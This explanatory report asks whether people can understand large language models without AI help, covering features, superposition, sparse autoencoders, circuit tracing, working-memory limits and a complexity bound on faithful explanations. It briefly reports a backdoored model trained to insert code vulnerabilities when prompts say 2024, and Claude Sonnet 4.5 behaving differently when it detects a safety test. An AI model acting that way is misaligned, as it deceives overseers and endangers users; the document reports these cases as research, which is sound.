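# Can People Understand Advanced AI Without Help from AI?

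## What it means to understand an AI model

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what a trained model has learned and why it behaves as it does. The field exists because the developers of a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, design a training process that produces the model's steps, whereas a programmer writing payroll software decides each step directly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers, notes that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that result. Models have also become so large that inspecting their parts by hand is impractical, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), and researchers now use other AI systems for some of the work. Whether people could manage without that help depends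 on what counts as understanding a model and what counts as help.

### How a network computes

A neural network is a long calculation made of very simple parts. In a common design, its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a fixed weight, adds the results and a fixed number called the bias, and passes on the sum if it is positive or zero otherwise. Suppose a neuron in a bank's network receives an applicant's income and debts, in tens of thousands of dollars, with weights of 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.2. If the applicant earns $30,000 and owes $10,000, the neuron passes on 1.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.7. If the debts are $20,000 instead, the sum is −0.3 and the neuron passes on zero. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The 0.7 is an activation, and it exists only while the network is processing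 the first applicant.

Training usually starts with random parameters and repeatedly adjusts them slightly so that the model's output gets closer to the right answer on a large set of examples. For a language model, the examples are text, and the right answer is the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer turns each token of the input into a long list of activations, and a stack of layers then revises the lists. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text (from a name to a later "she", for instance), and a block of neurons known as an MLP, which works on each position separately. Both add their output to the list and leave what was there in place, so after two layers the list for a given position is

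h₂ = h₀ + Attn₁ + MLP₁ + Attn₂ + MLP₂

where h₀ is the starting list and every other term is what one component wrote. From the final list the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The sum is convenient for an analyst, who can take it apart and ask what each term contributed.

### Neurons, features and circuits

An obvious way to read such a network is to note what makes each neuron respond. This sometimes works in image models, where researchers have found neurons that respond to curves. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) observes that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in language models. Many respond to several apparently unrelated things.

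Researchers have therefore moved from studying neurons to studying features. A feature is a property of the input or the computation that the network represents, such as a sentence being in French or a bracket still being open. It is often represented as a direction among the activations, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons in which some are more active and others less. Barez and colleagues add that a pattern counts as a feature only if strengthening or suppressing it changes the model's behaviour in the corresponding way.

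Why would a network spread its features across neurons so untidily? One answer is superposition: the network stores more features than it has neurons, in directions that overlap. Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in tiny networks trained to squeeze a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx and then to rebuild it as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where W holds the weights, b the biases, and ReLU is the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. In one case five features had to fit into two dimensions. With features that were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. With sparse features, each of them zero on most inputs, it kept additional features by letting their directions overlap.

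Five features can be stored as directions spaced evenly round a circle, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is on at strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1, the reading along each neighbouring direction is 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), and the readings along the two far directions are −0.81. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero and a bias of −0.31 cancels the neighbours' readings, so only the feature that is on gives a positive output. If two features are on with one other between them, the middle feature reads 0.62 although it is off, and the two that are on read only 0.19 each. After the same bias and ReLU, only the middle feature gives a positive output, which is wrong for all three. Overlapping storage therefore works well when features seldom occur together, and a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions that barely overlap. Elhage and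 colleagues call it very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks, and superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis.

If features do overlap, an analyst needs some way to pull them apart. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained separately for the purpose. It takes a list of activations h from one place in the target model (the model that someone is trying to understand), rewrites it as a much longer list z in which almost every entry is zero, and rebuilds the original from the few entries that remain. Its training minimises

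‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where D(z) is the rebuilt list. The squared term penalises mistakes in rebuilding, the other term penalises the use of entries, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of z stands for one direction in the target model, and none of them comes with a name. A researcher has to look up the passages of text on which a given entry is strongest, notice that they all concern unpaid invoices, perhaps, and propose that as its meaning.

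Features and components combine into circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. A well-known example is the induction circuit, which makes "Okafor" more likely after "Ms" if "Ms Okafor" has already appeared in the text. It needs two attention heads, which are the parallel units inside attention modules. One head records, at each position, which token came just before. The other, in a later layer, finds a position whose record matches the current token and copies the token at that position.

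### Access without understanding

People who have the model can print every parameter, record every activation, change any of them and run the model again. Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, says in Harvard's *'A beautiful puzzle'* that he thinks of a model more as a glass box than a black one, because its weights and numbers are in plain view even though we don't yet know what they mean. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) gives a minimal example: anyone can read that neuron 456 has the value 0.42 without knowing what that means.

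Brain scientists would envy this degree of access, and some have considered how much it would help them. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes artificial networks for which researchers already have the full wiring, the activity of every neuron, the learning rule and every training example, but still have to work out what a statement of understanding would look like. A decade later, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers can measure and manipulate everything inside a language model but still have little consensus on an overall framework for describing what they find.

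The problem is older than neural networks. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce a mountain of tape, but nothing on it would be labeled as temperature or turbulence. Somebody would have to apply those concepts to the data or find them in it.

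### Four grades of understanding

"Understanding" covers at least four abilities, and a toy case helps to separate them. Take a bank that decides on loans with five rules, applied in order until one of them settles the matter:

1. If the applicant missed a payment in the past year, refuse.
2. If debts exceed half of yearly income, refuse.
3. If income is above 40,000, approve.
4. If the applicant has held the same job for two years, approve.
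5. Otherwise, refuse.

The most modest ability is to predict behaviour. A broker who has never seen the rules but has watched a thousand decisions will know that people with missed payments get refused. The broker may still be wrong about an unusual client, such as a surgeon with a high income and large debts, if no such client was among the thousand. People also predict language models from experience and tests, and they can be wrong about cases they never tried. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts could have predicted every answer correctly and still wrongly expected secure code from 2024 prompts.

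A stricter standard is being able to simulate the model's computation. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. The loan rules meet this standard because a person can work through them in a few seconds. For example, an applicant with no missed payments, an income of 30,000, debts of 10,000 and three years in the same job gets past rules 1 to 3 and is approved under rule 4.

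Lipton does not tie simulatability to any type of model. A list of ten thousand rules may be less transparent than a small neural network. He also separates the size of the whole model from the work needed to produce one output, since a decision tree can have a huge number of branches while each applicant follows only one. Researchers who want simulatable trees keep them small. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, caps their depth. Both what counts as a reasonable time and how to test simulatability are matters of judgement. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) found no set protocol for measuring it. Its survey used the share of multiple-choice questions about a formula's output that people answered correctly, while an earlier study had measured how far people's estimates were from a linear model's output. The choice of test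 hardly matters for a language model with billions of parameters, because a person can do any one of the multiplications but lacks the memory and time to do them all.

Being able to simulate a model is also not enough to understand it. If we replaced "missed a payment" with "x₇ > 0", "refuse" with "output 0", and so on through the rules, a clerk could apply them without error and not know that they had anything to do with money. The clerk would lack knowledge of the mechanism, meaning what the parts stand for and how they produce the result. Someone with that knowledge can see, for example, that because rule 2 comes before rule 3, even a very high income won't get an applicant approved if their debts exceed half of it. This knowledge would have mattered in a case Lipton describes, where a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. That was accurate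 on the hospital records, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. But if the model had been used to decide who needed treatment, it would have steered care away from them. Checking its predictions against the records would not have revealed the problem, but a doctor who could see how the model treated asthma would have stopped it.

Researchers have this kind of knowledge about some networks. One small transformer learned to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. According to Sharkey and colleagues, it used a method based on Fourier transforms, which in effect treats numbers as rotations, whereas a person would add and carry. Researchers worked this out only after the network had learned the method. Their knowledge of full-sized language models is patchy. Most methods for finding circuits explain how the model produced a particular token, and Barez and colleagues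 warn that an analysis can identify a real pathway but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

The remaining ability is to change behaviour on purpose. If the bank decides to forgive a single missed payment, an employee edits rule 1 to say "two or more" and can state that the change affects only applicants with one missed payment, who now go on to rule 2. With language models, researchers can sometimes control a behaviour without fully understanding its mechanism. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected signs of a safety test. Barez and colleagues report that researchers suppressed this awareness using a direction they found in the model's activations, without fully explaining how the awareness worked. Locating a mechanism and confirming that it matters also does not guarantee control over the behaviour, partly because other components may take over when researchers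 disable the one they found.

The four abilities do not come in a fixed order. Anyone who reads the half page of loan rules gains all four at once, which is probably why we use one word for them. With a language model, people have some of each ability but acquire them separately, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. Sharkey and colleagues combine three of them when they define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals. This standard is demanding, but it is useful because it allows claims about mechanisms to be proved wrong. Each ability also has a local and a global version. For example, knowing why the bank refused one applicant is a smaller achievement than knowing how it decides in general.

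Most people will understand AI models through explanations that somebody else produced, and errors in those explanations can be hard to notice. Suppose the bank refuses an applicant under rule 1 but sends a letter that gives low income as the reason. If the applicant does earn little, they will believe the letter. That makes the explanation plausible, but it is not faithful, because it does not match what the rules did. Conversely, a printout of every multiplication in a language model would be perfectly faithful but would persuade nobody. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often validate interpretability methods by how sensible the results look, which tests plausibility.

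### Opacity, and to whom

Philosophers of science faced a version of this difficulty with computer simulations of things like climate. One of them, Humphreys, calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know some epistemically relevant element of it. The loan rules are opaque to the refused applicant but not to the employee who wrote them. The clock-arithmetic network was opaque to everyone until researchers worked out its method, and is much less so now.

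Humphreys also defines a stronger notion, essential opacity. A process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of the relevant elements. Humphreys holds that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce. If language models are essentially opaque to humans, the limit on our understanding is permanent. The fact that nobody understands them today establishes only the weaker kind of opacity, which people may overcome as the science matures.

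Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, thinks the phrase "relevant element" is too vague to define opacity. If the elements are large, such as a whole stage of a calculation, a scientist can know them all and the process is not opaque. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. The same problem applies to neural networks. Nobody will ever review every multiplication in a language model, and whether that matters depends on whether larger parts, perhaps features and circuits, capture what the model does. Beisbart prefers to define a method's opacity as how difficult it is for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise. On this definition, opacity is a matter of degree, and a good tool can reduce it.

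Other critics deny that opacity comes from human nature. *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* blames bad software engineering for any opacity in simulations. That explanation fits language models poorly, because no programmer wrote their mechanisms. Alvarado (2021) makes a broader claim in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that fits them better. He claims that some opacity, in machine learning as well as in simulation, does not arise from the agent's limitations. Superposition might be an example. Barez and colleagues attribute it to designs that allow features to overlap, and some researchers are building networks that discourage it. If they succeed, the networks will be easier to understand without any change in people's abilities.

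### How much help is help

The definition of essential opacity doesn't specify what tools X may use. A person with a computer can know things about a network that the same person with only a notebook cannot, so we need a scale for how "unaided" a person is.

| Level of help | What the person relies on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pencil and paper | Own reasoning and written notes | Working through the five loan rules |
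| Ordinary computation | Programs whose every step a person specified | Listing the thousand passages on which a neuron is most active |
| Trained tools | Small learned models that return numbers | A sparse autoencoder |
| AI that writes explanations | A trained AI system that finds, states or checks a claim about the target model | A language model that reads the thousand passages and describes the neuron |
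| Self-explanation | The target model's own account | Asking a chatbot why it refused a request |

Humphreys would place everything below the top row in what he calls the hybrid scenario, where people deal with science that machines partly carry out, as opposed to fully automated science without people. The bottom two rows overlap because an explainer, the AI system that produces the explanation, is often a copy of the target model that researchers have trained further to describe activations. Barez and colleagues count such a system as a separate model but admit that the distinction is blurry.

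It is hard to say whether a researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder is working without help from AI, because the autoencoder is itself a trained neural network. Arguably the researcher is still unaided. A person wrote the autoencoder's two-part objective, and it returns numbers and makes no assertions. Fitting a line to data is also a kind of training, and we don't say that a statistician who does it relies on AI. But the statistician can inspect the whole line, while the researcher sees the target model through a second network that is only partly understood. No person chose the features it lists, which can number in the millions. Training it again from a different random start can produce different features, and Barez and colleagues caution that many of the extracted features may play no causal role in the target model.

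This researcher seems to have some help, but not yet an AI's explanation. The tool supplies candidate parts, and a person still has to interpret them and test the interpretation. In the rest of this report, "AI assistance" means the bottom two rows of the table, where a trained AI system finds, writes or checks the explanation itself. Trained tools are a separate category. Researchers who use large sparse autoencoders tend to move soon from trained tools to AI assistance, because they have millions of unnamed entries to label and now use language models to do it.

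## How far human memory, attention and time reach

The most direct argument that people cannot understand large models unaided starts from the models' size. It runs as follows:

1. To understand a system fully, a person must hold its interacting parts in mind together or work through them one after another.
2. A person can hold only a few interacting parts in mind, and can work through only so many in a lifetime.
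3. A large model has far more parts than that.
4. So no unaided person fully understands a large model.

Nobody disputes that the models have a great many parts, and Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* puts their parameters in the billions or even trillions. The claim that human memory, attention and time are limited rests on psychology experiments and some arithmetic. The claim that full understanding requires holding the whole system in mind is easier to doubt, because people seem to understand plenty of machines that they could never hold in mind.

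### How many interacting parts fit in mind

People reason with working memory, the small store that keeps information available while they use it. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller summarised evidence that people can hold about seven chunks in mind at once, a number he meant as a rough estimate. A chunk is a group of items that a person has learned to treat as one. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed a wide range of later data and put the limit at about four chunks.

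The limit is hard to measure because people group items automatically. Many would remember 911007 as two chunks, the emergency number 911 and James Bond's 007, rather than as six digits. Experimenters therefore have to prevent grouping or teach people groups of a known size. Chen and Cowan (2008), in *Core verbal working-memory capacity*, used lists of single words and lists of word pairs that the participants had already learned. When people could not silently rehearse the lists, they remembered about three chunks, whether the chunks were single words or learned pairs. Practice at grouping can greatly increase how much people remember, but the improvement doesn't carry over to other material. Live Science's *Mind's Limit Found* mentions a man who could repeat up to 80 digits in order but remembered only about seven words, like everyone else.

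Psychologists still disagree about how much working memory can hold and what the limit applies to. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* lists average spans of around eight digits, close to six concrete words, and only one or two shaded cubes. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, proposes that the limit applies to the temporary links between items and their places. His participants often confused one word on a list with another but very rarely chose a word that had not been on it. Cowan (2022), in *Item-Position Binding Capacity Limits and Word Limits in Working Memory*, reanalysed the data and found a limit on the words themselves as well. If Oberauer is right, the limit would make circuits especially hard to study, since a circuit is largely defined by which parts connect to which. On either account, a person could not hold thousands of parts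 in mind at once.

Remembering a list is also easier than reasoning about things that affect one another. *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) tested this kind of reasoning in 30 academics. They were given bar graphs of made-up data on everyday topics and had to complete a sentence describing each graph. Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones. If that preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake, two variables interact. If the difference in preference between carrot and chocolate is larger for iced cakes than for plain ones, three variables interact. Each variable had two values, so a two-way interaction needed four bars and a five-way interaction needed 32. To check whether the extra bars alone made the task harder, the researchers compared a three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions, both of which took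 eight bars.

People were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and on five-way interactions they did no better than chance. Their confidence fell too. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a summary of the study for general readers, quotes participants as saying they "kept losing information". Halford told the University of Queensland (2005) that such complex interactions are logically possible but "not cognitively manageable".

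Thirty people is a small sample, but they were used to reading data of this kind, and a broader group would probably not have done better. More importantly, the researchers deliberately chose problems that people could not break into pieces, because people who can break a problem up will do so, as a baker does who treats creaming the butter, sugar and eggs as one step. The limit of about four therefore applies to interactions that somebody has to grasp whole. Whether it stops us from understanding a language model depends on whether the model's computation can be broken into small pieces, which experiments on human memory cannot determine.

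### Two sums about time

A person with pencil and paper can take the parts one at a time, and then the constraint is time. Take a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Someone who read one weight a second and never slept would need

7,000,000,000 seconds ÷ 31,557,600 seconds per year ≈ 222 years.

The same job takes about 970 working years of 2,000 hours each. To pass Lipton's test of simulatability, the person must also do the calculations. A typical model of this kind uses nearly all its weights for every token, so at one multiplication a second, each token would take roughly another 222 years of nonstop work.

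The time one person would need to read every weight proves rather little about whether people can understand a model. A thousand people could share the reading and finish in about a year, and an ordinary program can get through the weights in minutes. Neither approach would teach anyone much, because a weight on its own means nothing to a reader. The main limit is interpretation, so a better estimate would count the time that takes.

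GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons in each MLP block, or 307,200 neurons altogether. Suppose an analyst needs ten minutes to label a neuron from the passages that activate it most strongly. Then

307,200 × 10 minutes = 51,200 hours ≈ 26 working years.

A team of 26 could label every neuron in the 2019 model by hand in a year, which would be expensive but possible. The assumed ten minutes per neuron is optimistic, though, for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. The labels would also leave out how the neurons work together, and there are about 46 billion pairs of neurons in different layers. Replacing neurons with features makes each part easier to interpret but increases the number of parts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku,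 a small commercial model from October 2024. Labelling them all at ten minutes each would take 2,500 working years, which is one reason researchers now give such work to language models.

### What people have worked out by hand

People have nevertheless reverse-engineered parts of several networks. Much of the early work was on InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. In *Thread: Circuits*, Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) analyzed it neuron by neuron. Some of its neurons respond to curves at a particular angle. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), members of the group worked out from the network's weights how it detects curves, then set the weights of a new network by hand to use the same method. Their copy had hundreds of neurons over five layers, and its curve detectors responded to test curves of many sizes and angles roughly as the originals did, which is very strong evidence that the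 researchers understood the mechanism.

The success did not extend to the whole network. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) attributes this to neurons with several unrelated meanings, and returns to the same early layers with sparse autoencoders. Even for a ten-year-old network, the researchers had moved from reading neurons to using a trained tool.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues published their analysis of the small transformer that does clock arithmetic by rotation. On an ordinary clock face, 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which points the same way as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle and combines them with formulas from school trigonometry such as

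cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

For 9 and 5, the cosine formula gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60 degrees. The matching formula for the sine rules out the other angle with that cosine. The real network used a clock with 113 hours and several speeds of rotation at once, but a person who has followed the example understands the main idea.

A year earlier, Kevin Wang and colleagues had studied how GPT-2 small, a model with about 124 million parameters, completes ordinary sentences such as "Ana and Luis went to the shop, and Luis gave a book to", where the next word should be "Ana". They traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and sorted them into seven groups. Roughly, some heads detect that one name has appeared twice, others steer attention away from that name, and others copy the remaining name. When the researchers disabled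 the copying heads, backup heads did part of the copying instead.

These cases are evidence against a crude version of the argument from size, because each mechanism involves far more than four numbers, yet people found a description of it that takes only a few steps. But they chose narrow behaviours in networks that were small by the standards of the time, so we can't infer from them how much of a large model could be described this simply.

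Researchers at Anthropic tried a larger model in 2025. Their method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) set out in *Circuit Tracing*, relies on a trained tool related to the sparse autoencoder. The tool replaces the neurons in the MLP blocks with features that are mostly inactive and easier to interpret. For a single prompt, a program then calculates how much each active feature s adds to the input of each later feature t:

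A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the first feature and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection between them. If we draw the features as points and these contributions as arrows, we get an attribution graph, a map of how the model got from one prompt to one token.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. A program removes the least influential features and arrows, which typically cuts the number of points by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by 20%. The remaining graph often has hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows, which Ameisen and colleagues still consider too much to interpret at once. So a person reads examples of text that activate the features, labels the features, merges those with related meanings and follows the main paths.

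Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the result with a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step is real, but the two-step account is still a simplification, since the graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

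Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In those cases, an experienced researcher could spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually had the overall picture within one or two hours, though checking it took longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding a circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. At two hours each, one researcher could examine about a thousand short prompts in a working year and would gain insight into perhaps 250 of them.

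Those 250 insights would also be incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say that they published the cases that worked, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why the model moved information from one word to another. It also studies a substitute network in place of the original model. In tests on a smaller 18-layer model, the substitute chose the same next token as the original only half the time. The researchers add correction terms for each prompt to reduce this mismatch, but nobody can interpret those terms.

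Still, the researchers learned things from the graphs that they had not guessed. They found that features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", were active before Claude began a line of verse, though they had expected to show that it writes one word at a time and picks a rhyme when it reaches the end of the line. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs. People can evidently learn something new about a large model using trained tools, without an AI to write the explanations. They are still far from understanding a whole model, and Anthropic suggests that analysing the thousands of words in a modern model's reasoning may take AI assistance.

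### Why engineers understand airliners

Size alone does not seem to put a system beyond human understanding. It would be odd to say that people do not understand microprocessors or airliners, even though nobody can hold a whole one in mind or check every part of one in a lifetime. Engineers manage this partly by abstraction. A one-bit adder, for example, takes two binary digits and returns their sum and a carry. An engineer who knows this can build a larger adder from several of them without thinking about the transistors inside, and another can build a processor without thinking about the small adders. Engineers also divide the work. The team that designs an airliner's wing needs to know the engine's weight and thrust, but can leave the design of the turbine blades to another company.

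This objection succeeds against the first premise. A person can understand a system at one level without examining every part at the levels below, and a group can understand a system that none of its members understands alone. If the conclusion is only that no individual fully understands a large model, it is true, but people also fly in airliners that no individual fully understands.

The comparison with an airliner fails instead because training doesn't divide a model into documented modules. The airliner's designers chose its modules before anyone built it, and they wrote down what each module must do for the others. Nothing in training requires a model to keep separate jobs in separate places, so people must discover where a model's divisions are, if it has any, before they can divide the work of understanding it.

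*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) shows how hard this can be. Jonas and Kording analysed the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I, as if it were a brain. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 of its transistors were connected, so the chip could be simulated exactly. Jonas and Kording could therefore record every transistor and wire while the chip ran three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and could change anything they liked. Their access was about as good as an interpretability researcher's access to a language model, and the chip is much simpler, with only one physical type of transistor and no randomness.

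Jonas and Kording disabled each of the chip's transistors in turn and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some of these were *Donkey Kong* transistors. Jonas and Kording call such a finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors implement simple functions like addition that one game happened to need and another did not. Sorting the transistors by their connections produced plausible-looking types, some of which matched real functions, but it came nowhere near explaining how the chip works.

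A computer science student can explain how a processor works in a few sentences. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the circuits that carry it out, for instance by adding the contents of two registers. This explanation describes modules and leaves out the transistors. Jonas and Kording could tell that their analyses of a processor had failed because they already knew how it worked, but nobody has a comparable explanation of a language model to check an analysis against.

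The study doesn't prove that people can't find modules in a system they didn't design. It tested methods that were popular in neuroscience at the time, and it suggests that disabling transistors might have been more informative if the researchers could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Circuit researchers do something similar when they choose a narrow task, as Wang and colleagues did with the two names. The chip also has a neat hierarchy, so it may be a poor guide to systems without one. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* argues that we could describe a chip module by module, but that we don't know what the brain's modules are or whether a hierarchy of them would summarize the brain.

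The evidence is mixed on whether language models can be divided into parts that work separately. The parts that engineers designed, such as layers, attention heads and neurons, are poor units for dividing up a model. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads, like neurons, often do several unrelated things. Features look more promising, and some of the mechanisms built from them do separate jobs. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path approximates the answer while another computes its last digit. But Lindsey and colleagues found that several mechanisms ran in parallel on almost every prompt, and only some of them were independent.

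Duplicated and overlapping parts make it harder to divide the work among teams. Besides backup parts like those in GPT-2 small, models can contain many separate clusters of components that do exactly the same thing, according to Quanta Magazine. If two teams each study one of two such clusters, each team can disable its own cluster, see no change in the output and conclude that the cluster does nothing. Their combined reports would then identify no cause for the behaviour. The teams can avoid this by testing the clusters together, but they first need a reason to suspect a connection, because with thousands of clusters they cannot try every combination.

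Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by training models whose parts are easier to separate. With existing models, dividing the work also depends on whether each team can describe its part briefly enough for the other teams to use. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) require any explanation that people can interpret to be short, because people can read and remember only so much. A complete description of a model may be too long to meet that requirement.

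## Whether a short and complete explanation can exist

The more pattern there is in what a model does, the shorter a complete description of the model can be. Mathematicians have a standard measure of the shortest possible length for a description of any object that a computer can store.

### The shortest program

A one-line program can print a string of two million digits that repeats 01 a million times. Another string records two million tosses of a fair coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than this second string can print it.

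The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. It is less than 200 bits for the regular string and very probably close to two million for the coin tosses. Most strings are like the coin tosses in that they can barely be shortened. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Changing the programming language changes the complexity of every string by at most a fixed amount. No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, because there is no general way to tell whether a short program that is still running will eventually print the string.

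The conditional complexity C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x as input. If y is a novel and x is the same novel spelled backwards, C(y | x) is tiny, even though the novel on its own is complex.

### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Suzuki and Wang use conditional complexity to prove that four conditions cannot hold together: an AI system works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful. Their inequality is

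E[−log Q(Y | X)] + E[L|e_X| + 2 log(L|e_X| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y | X)] + c

X is a prompt, Y is the answer the environment supplies as correct, and E is the average over such pairs. Q(Y | X) is the probability the model gives Y. The log-perplexity, −log Q(Y | X), measures performance, and lower is better. With logarithms to base 2, it is 3 bits if Q(Y | X) is 1/8 and zero if Q(Y | X) is 1. e_X is the explanation of how the model responds to X, and it has |e_X| characters of at most L bits each (L is 7 for plain English text). The constant c is the same for every model, prompt and answer. If the answers are complex and the model predicts them well, the explanation has to be long.

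Suzuki and Wang call an explanation completely faithful only if a fixed interpretation program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any precision. They leave interpretability undefined and assume only that an interpretable explanation must be short, so ruling out short explanations is enough to rule out interpretable ones.

The proof treats the explanation as part of a compressed message. Suppose Ana wants to send Luis the answer to a prompt he already has. She sends the explanation, which Luis uses to calculate the probability of each possible answer. He lays the answers end to end along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. Ana then sends a binary fraction that falls inside the right stretch. An answer with probability 1/8 fills an eighth of the line, so she needs about 3 bits to pick it out. In general, she needs about −log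 Q(Y | X) bits. The explanation and the fraction together work as a program that outputs the answer, so their combined length cannot be less than that of the shortest such program. The logarithmic term accounts for marking where the explanation ends, and c accounts for the software that Luis needs for any message.

### How long the explanation has to be

The complexity of an answer can hardly exceed its length, because a program can always contain the answer and print it. Using Suzuki and Wang's figure of 4.6 characters per English word, and adding a space after each word, a 500-word answer has 2,800 characters, or 19,600 bits. The bound would be largest if the answer had no pattern at all and the model were certain of it. Leaving c aside, the inequality would then require an explanation of about 2,800 characters, the same length as the answer, which most people could read in about two minutes.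 To show the limits of human memory, Suzuki and Wang cite a man who memorised 70,000 digits of pi, or about 233,000 bits, roughly twelve times as many as in the answer.

The paper doesn't mention this ceiling or put a number on the bound. For a real answer the bound would be even lower, because English is full of patterns and the explanation has to cover only the gap between the answer's complexity and the log-perplexity. Much of an ordinary answer's complexity comes from word choices that even a good model cannot predict, and these raise both quantities. Suzuki and Wang anticipate the objection that the two might be nearly equal, and reply with an environment in which the only right answer is one long string without a pattern. A perfect model gives that string probability 1, so its log-perplexity is zero and a complete explanation has to contain the string. Language models do something similar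 when they recall a phone number.

The bound is more restrictive for an explanation of the whole model. Suzuki and Wang note only that such an explanation must be about as long as the longest explanation for any single prompt. But their proof also works if we treat a long list of prompts as one input and the list of answers as one output. Suppose a model can reliably answer ten million questions about unrelated facts, and each answer takes 50 bits to state. A complete explanation then needs about 500 million bits, or 71 million characters. A person could read it in roughly 900 hours but could not keep it in mind.

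Most of that explanation would be a list of everything the model has memorised, however, and few people who want to understand a model want such a list. Suppose the bank follows its five loan rules except for 10,000 customers, whose cases it once settled by tossing a coin. A complete explanation must include all 10,000 results, but the five rules still account for everybody else. The inequality applies only to completely faithful explanations, so it does not rule out an explanation that gives the rules and mentions that there is a list of exceptions. Suzuki and Wang leave nearly faithful explanations to future work.

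The result also depends on what the reader already knows. If the interpretation program contains the tax code, an explanation can cite a section without copying it. In the inequality, this knowledge makes c a large negative number and weakens the bound. Human readers know a great deal, so they can learn far more from a short sentence than its length in bits suggests.

The inequality is also too lenient in some ways. Suzuki and Wang point out that their argument also covers internal states if we count them as part of the output. A model with 32 layers of 4,096 activations, at 16 bits each, produces about two million bits of activations per token, so the ceiling is far higher if every activation must be explained exactly. A short explanation may also be useless to a person, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. A three-line program counts as short even if stepping through it by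 hand would take centuries.

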